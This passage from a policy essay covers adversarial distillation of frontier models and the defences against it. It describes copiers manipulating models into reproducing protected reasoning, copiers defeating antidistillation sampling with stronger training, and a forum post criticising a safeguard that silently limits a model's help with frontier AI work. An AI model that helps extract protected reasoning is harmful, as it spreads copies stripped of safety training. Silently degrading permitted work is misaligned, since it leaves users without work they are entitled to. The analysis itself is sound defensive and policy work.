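Toner accepts that extraction gives Chinese developers a boost, but warned the Senate that focusing on it too narrowly could be counterproductive if it draws attention away from other threats. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Toner was speaking about intellectual property, but her warning applies even more to misuse, because stolen weights include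 even the abilities that the developer's filters would have blocked a copier from seeing. A developer that moved security staff from guarding its weights to hunting for copiers could easily make misuse more likely.

Other critics question why the companies are raising the alarm. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that new rights over model outputs would protect AI companies more than the public and would keep legitimate open models out of the market. Sokhansanj does not dismiss the safety risk. Before Congress adopts stronger measures, he wants CAISI to study whether extraction materially improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai goes further and describes American policy as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competitive order around it, aligned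 with American interests.

The companies' own statements partly support these critics. In its February announcement, Anthropic used extraction to argue for export controls on chips, and the copiers it described were mainly after coding and reasoning, which Anthropic sells. Extraction harms Anthropic's business directly, but how much it harms the public depends on what the copiers train and publish. Sokhansanj's best example, from July, was that DeepSeek had built one of China's most powerful models with far fewer exchanges than its rivals. Anthropic has since weakened that example by reporting a much larger DeepSeek campaign.

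A company's commercial motive is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make its claims false. AISI has provided such evidence on the hacking ability of Chinese models. It sells no models and belongs to neither of the two rival governments, and its results are more worrying than most of what the companies said in February. But nearly all the evidence on how much of that ability came from extraction still comes from Anthropic.

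## Preventing extraction and limiting the harm from copies

Because the original's developer has no control over a copy, most defences try to reduce what a copier can collect from the original. A rough formula shows where they act:

useful harvest = q × s × v

Here q is the number of queries the copier sends, s is the share that return the material the copier wants, and v is how much a model learns from each of those. Identity checks and bans reduce q, protecting the reasoning traces reduces s, and altering the answers reduces v. Because the factors multiply, several imperfect defences can combine into a strong one. Halving q, cutting s by 90% and cutting v by 20% would reduce the total the model learns to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4% of the original amount.

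### Finding and closing accounts

Detection depends on patterns across many requests. In its February announcement, Anthropic described filters for detecting attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and tools for finding accounts that act together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still made over 13 million exchanges.

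Anthropic also tightened identity checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that copiers had abused most often. These checks add work for students and small companies, who have the best claim to easy access.

Bans do little if copiers can replace accounts quickly, so the speed of detection matters more than the number of bans. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Suppose an account lasts ten days before a ban and the copier needs six hours to replace it. The copier loses about 2% of its time. If the provider instead bans each account after six hours, the copier loses half its time.

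Resellers make detection harder. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through services that mix their traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The provider sees the reseller's accounts and may never learn who the buyer is. A reseller could also keep its customers' exchanges and sell them later as data for training a copy, and the original model's defences would not detect that sale.

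Companies can see more of an extraction campaign if they pool what they know. Anthropic shares technical signs of extraction with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and in some cases partners who had seen the same actors confirmed its findings. Sharing can also help other developers protect their models. A copier can choose the least protected of several strong models, as Zhipu did, so one developer's defences achieve much less if its rivals have none.

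### Protecting reasoning traces

Much of the recent work on defences concerns reasoning traces. Lambert thinks distillation matters most for these traces, because they give a model its first habits of reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its reasoning models' traces since the o series, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. *The Distillation Game* found that a copy can still learn from summaries, but less than from full traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own experiments on programming and defensive security, models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

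Summaries alone are not enough in a long conversation, because the model needs its own earlier reasoning to continue. Anthropic therefore sends the full reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

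On several of these models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes it harder for a banned copier to continue harvested conversations from a new account. It also protects honest customers, because a leaked conversation no longer exposes private information in the hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, shows why encryption alone isn't enough. The campaign aimed to collect the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models and had begun by the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database or users' stored conversations. OpenAI called the activity consistent with adversarial distillation, its term for extraction. Anthropic's report of the same month describes several Chinese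 laboratories pursuing Claude's reasoning traces that summer, so copiers evidently wanted such reasoning from more than one company.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes a layered defence that combines training the model to resist extraction, checking individual requests and answers, and detecting and banning coordinated accounts. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

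DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施* (2026), a machine-written news summary in Chinese, reports that attempts to extract reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models. It also reports that OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for extraction.

At these rates, a copier using the same attacks would need about 270 times as many attempts to collect the same amount of reasoning from earlier prompts, but only about 25 times as many for the current prompt. Copiers will probably use whichever works better, so 25 is the more realistic figure. Sending 25 times as many requests would still be expensive and would make a campaign much easier to notice. But OpenAI trained the model to resist this kind of attack, and a test built from known attacks can't measure how well it resists new ones.

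Anthropic's figures come from real campaigns. In October, Anthropic wrote that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had made the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施*, a report for DoNews, adds that the false alarm rate was below 0.1% and that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic also compared the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against helping build biological weapons.

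Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the fall it measures could be larger than the real one. For example, if copiers used to take 1,000 units of reasoning and Anthropic recognised 900, but they now take 300 and hide it better so that Anthropic recognises only 45, the measured fall would be 95% when the real fall was 70%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the campaigns against Claude changed quickly when conditions did, and the defences are new. The check that ties reasoning to its conversation had been in force for at most six weeks when Anthropic announced its results, so copiers had had little time to look for another approach.

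A large laboratory could also learn a good deal from the exchanges that remain after a 99% cut. Such a cut to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left 1.5 million, while Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 traces to train s1. A leading laboratory's starting model already reasons well and would gain less from 1,000 traces than the s1 starting model did, so the cut probably matters, but it reduces the transfer of ability by far less than 99%.

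Anthropic's result also does not cover copying from plain answers, without reasoning traces, which was enough to produce Kaunismaa and colleagues' gains in hazardous chemistry. Protecting the traces should be most effective against large laboratories that want reasoning and agentic skills, and much less effective against anyone making a small copy specialised in one dangerous field.

### Making answers harder to learn from

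A provider can also leave the copier's access alone and make the answers worse training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, each with a probability, and several candidates are often about equally good. Antidistillation sampling favours those that would teach a copy the least. Leaving out a setting for overall randomness, the new probability of a word w is

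new probability of w ∝ p(w) × e^(λ·Δ(w))

Here p(w) is the probability the original model normally gives the word w. Δ(w) estimates how much worse a copy would become at some task if it were trained on that word, and λ sets how much weight this estimate gets. The provider doesn't know which starting model a copier will use, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in model of its own.

Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Training on the first would help a copy (Δ = −1), and training on the second would harm it (Δ = +1). With λ = 0.5, the first word's probability falls to about 0.36. An absurd word with a probability of one in a million and a Δ of +1 would stay below two in a million, but a large enough Δ could make it common. A larger λ harms the copy more, but it also puts more bad words in the original's answers.

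Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion weights as the original and one with 3 billion as the copy. The original could keep an accuracy of 70% while training on its answers left the copy worse than it had been with no training. When they instead made the original's word choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on the copy. Antidistillation sampling worked even though the stand-in model and the copy came from different developers.

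An original model that gets three in ten school-level problems wrong would still lose customers, and accuracy understates the damage from the defence. In one published example, from a setting where the original was right 71% of the time, the reasoning trace opens with unrelated words and a nonsensical refusal before reaching the correct answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should also be judged on whether people can read and use the traces.

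In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested the method against stronger copiers, using the same models and data. Against a copier who made no effort to counter the defence, as originally assumed, the method reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original's by 20%. Against somewhat more capable copiers, the copy's loss of accuracy often shrank to a few percent. One of these copiers sent no more queries than an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the weakened original, so a query limit that stopped it would also cut off honest customers.

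*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method at three strengths and found that training the copy with reinforcement learning easily defeated it. The copy had only half a billion weights, but the finding matters because every large laboratory accused of extraction can do reinforcement learning.

Other methods change the trace after the original model has written it. In Ma, Yeoh and colleagues' *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), copies trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on a broad knowledge test, roughly what guessing would achieve. But according to Libon and colleagues, this study and almost all others in the field assumed the same undemanding copier. They warn that relying on such a defence may be worse than having none, because the provider may stop looking for something better.

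At least one company has already used altered outputs. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showing that it inserted descriptions of invented tools into some sessions. The published evidence suggests that altering answers makes copying only slightly harder.

### Costs to customers and researchers

Even with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, most of the requests a filter flags can be honest, because most traffic is honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a copier and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 10 million requests, 1,000 come from copiers, and the filter flags about 10,000 from honest customers. Even if it flags every request from a copier, more than nine in ten flagged requests are innocent. A provider can reduce the harm to honest customers by closing an account only when many flags indicate copying.

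The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the service responds. When Claude Fable's filters flag possible extraction, the service switches to a weaker model and tells the user, according to the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. A customer who is told can complain or go elsewhere, while one who receives secretly altered answers may rely on a worse answer without knowing it. The post mainly objects to a different safeguard, which silently limits Fable's ability in work on developing frontier language models. It argues that no clear line separates such work from other AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's filters have tended to flag too much.

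Protecting a model's reasoning also causes problems for developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation or change the model's tools partway through, and Anthropic's new check may stop these programs from working until someone adapts them. The quick fix is to drop the earlier reasoning, but this can make the model use significantly more tokens. Anthropic has published other ways to make common changes like these.

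O'Shei raises a more direct safety objection. When an AI agent works on its own for hours, its reasoning is often where a customer can first see that it has gone wrong. If the customer sees only a summary or nothing, the agent may run longer before anyone stops it. The provider can still read the full reasoning, but it doesn't know what each customer wanted the agent to do. A provider could let trusted customers see the full reasoning under contract, but this would require more identity checks.

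These defences protect only future answers and can't remove what existing copies have learned. But in the chemistry experiments, a newer original produced a more dangerous copy, so a defence that works from now on could still prevent much of the transfer of dangerous capabilities.

### Government measures

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September mostly supports what the companies were already doing. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* says the advisory recommends comprehensive detection, targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, and sharing of intelligence between providers. Detection and intelligence sharing have the most evidence behind them. Changing responses has the weaknesses that Libon and colleagues found, and it exposes wrongly suspected customers to altered answers.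 China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

The White House had made a similar accusation in an April 2026 memorandum. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. A memorandum can set policy for federal agencies, but it can't create a new offence or bind a foreign laboratory.

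Penalties would need other powers. A House bill, H.R. 8283, addresses the subject. In July, Sokhansanj urged Congress to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before adopting stronger measures. The executive branch can already restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Commerce Department's Entity List, after which American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods such as advanced chips. Financial sanctions go further and can cut a company off from American banks and customers.

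The argument for penalties is that when a provider closes accounts, it doesn't make extraction expensive for a laboratory that can open new ones. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions for this reason, and the Just Security article argues for imposing costs on the laboratories. If the answers save a laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars in research, it can absorb the loss of some accounts much more easily than the loss of access to chips or foreign customers.

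Zhipu's record gives reason to doubt that putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List is enough to deter copying. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and by Anthropic's account Zhipu ran an extraction campaign in the summer of 2026. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's training, but it didn't deter the company from copying, and a laboratory that is short of chips has more reason to save effort by using another model's answers. The threat of sanctions might deter a company better than sanctions already in force, because the company could still avoid them.

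Penalties also require evidence that would stand up to challenge. Anthropic traced the extraction campaigns against its models through network addresses, payment details and data attached to requests, and in Moonshot's case matched this evidence to the public profiles of senior staff. That could support a case that a laboratory sent the queries, which is all a penalty for unauthorised collection would require. The agencies' advisory, which contains contradictory dates, is much weaker evidence of what any particular model gained from the queries.

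### The charge of hypocrisy and the risk to legitimate distillation

Some people mocked the American companies' complaints. Google's complaint concerned a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* called it ironic that the two companies complained of data theft, since AI developers have trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. Bouchard, who writes about AI on a personal site, added that many laboratories benefit from techniques similar to those they criticise in competitors.

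The charge of hypocrisy is a strong argument against giving AI companies new property rights in their models' answers. A company that considers it fair to learn from a novelist's published work without permission needs to explain why a competitor may not learn from answers it has paid for. The companies can reply that copiers used false identities and broke terms they had agreed to, which does differ from reading a public website. But that is a complaint about fraud and breach of contract, and it doesn't require a new right over the answers. The charge doesn't affect the case for measures justified only by the risk of misuse, because neither side's conduct changes how dangerous a copy stripped of its safety training is.

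Broad rules could also catch useful work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, credits authorised distillation with producing models small and efficient enough to run on a phone (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). A rule based on the original developer's permission would not affect this work, but it would threaten academic researchers who distil commercial models without formal permission. According to Toner, companies mostly tolerate these researchers. This subject depends on some of their work. For example, Naseh and colleagues trained models on R1's answers as part of their study of its censorship. An exemption for research that doesn't release a competing product would cover most of these researchers, although legislators would have to define it carefully.

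### Which measures reduce misuse

Almost every measure that protects the original model serves the developer's business, and some also reduce misuse. The overlap is largest in hacking, because it uses the same programming and reasoning skills that developers sell. Slowing the transfer of those skills to copies gives defenders more time, whatever the developer's motive. OpenAI cites this as one reason for protecting reasoning traces.

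In biology and chemistry, the commercial and public interests differ. Little of a developer's income depends on questions close to weapons work, so a defence designed to protect revenue would neglect them. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest watching for unusual concentrations of harmless questions in these fields, even when the volume is far below that of an industrial campaign. Such monitoring would flag working chemists, so developers would have to check customers before banning them.

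Sanctions for extraction mostly address commercial harm. They would treat a laboratory that keeps its copy behind good filters the same as one that publishes the weights without testing them, and they would not apply to a laboratory that published an equally dangerous model built without extraction. Governments worried mainly about misuse would do better to set conditions on release, such as requiring worst-case tests before anyone publishes the weights of a strong model. They could offer lighter treatment to a laboratory accused of extraction if it met those conditions.

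American law can't directly impose such tests on a Chinese laboratory, which is the best argument for using trade penalties at all. But Chinese officials told American officials in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, and both governments have reason to fear hackers and terrorists who can download the same files. They could agree on testing before release without settling how much of any Chinese model came from Claude. For models already released, most of the remaining options are steps that hosting sites and cloud providers can take, along with using the best closed models to fix vulnerable systems before open-weight models catch up.
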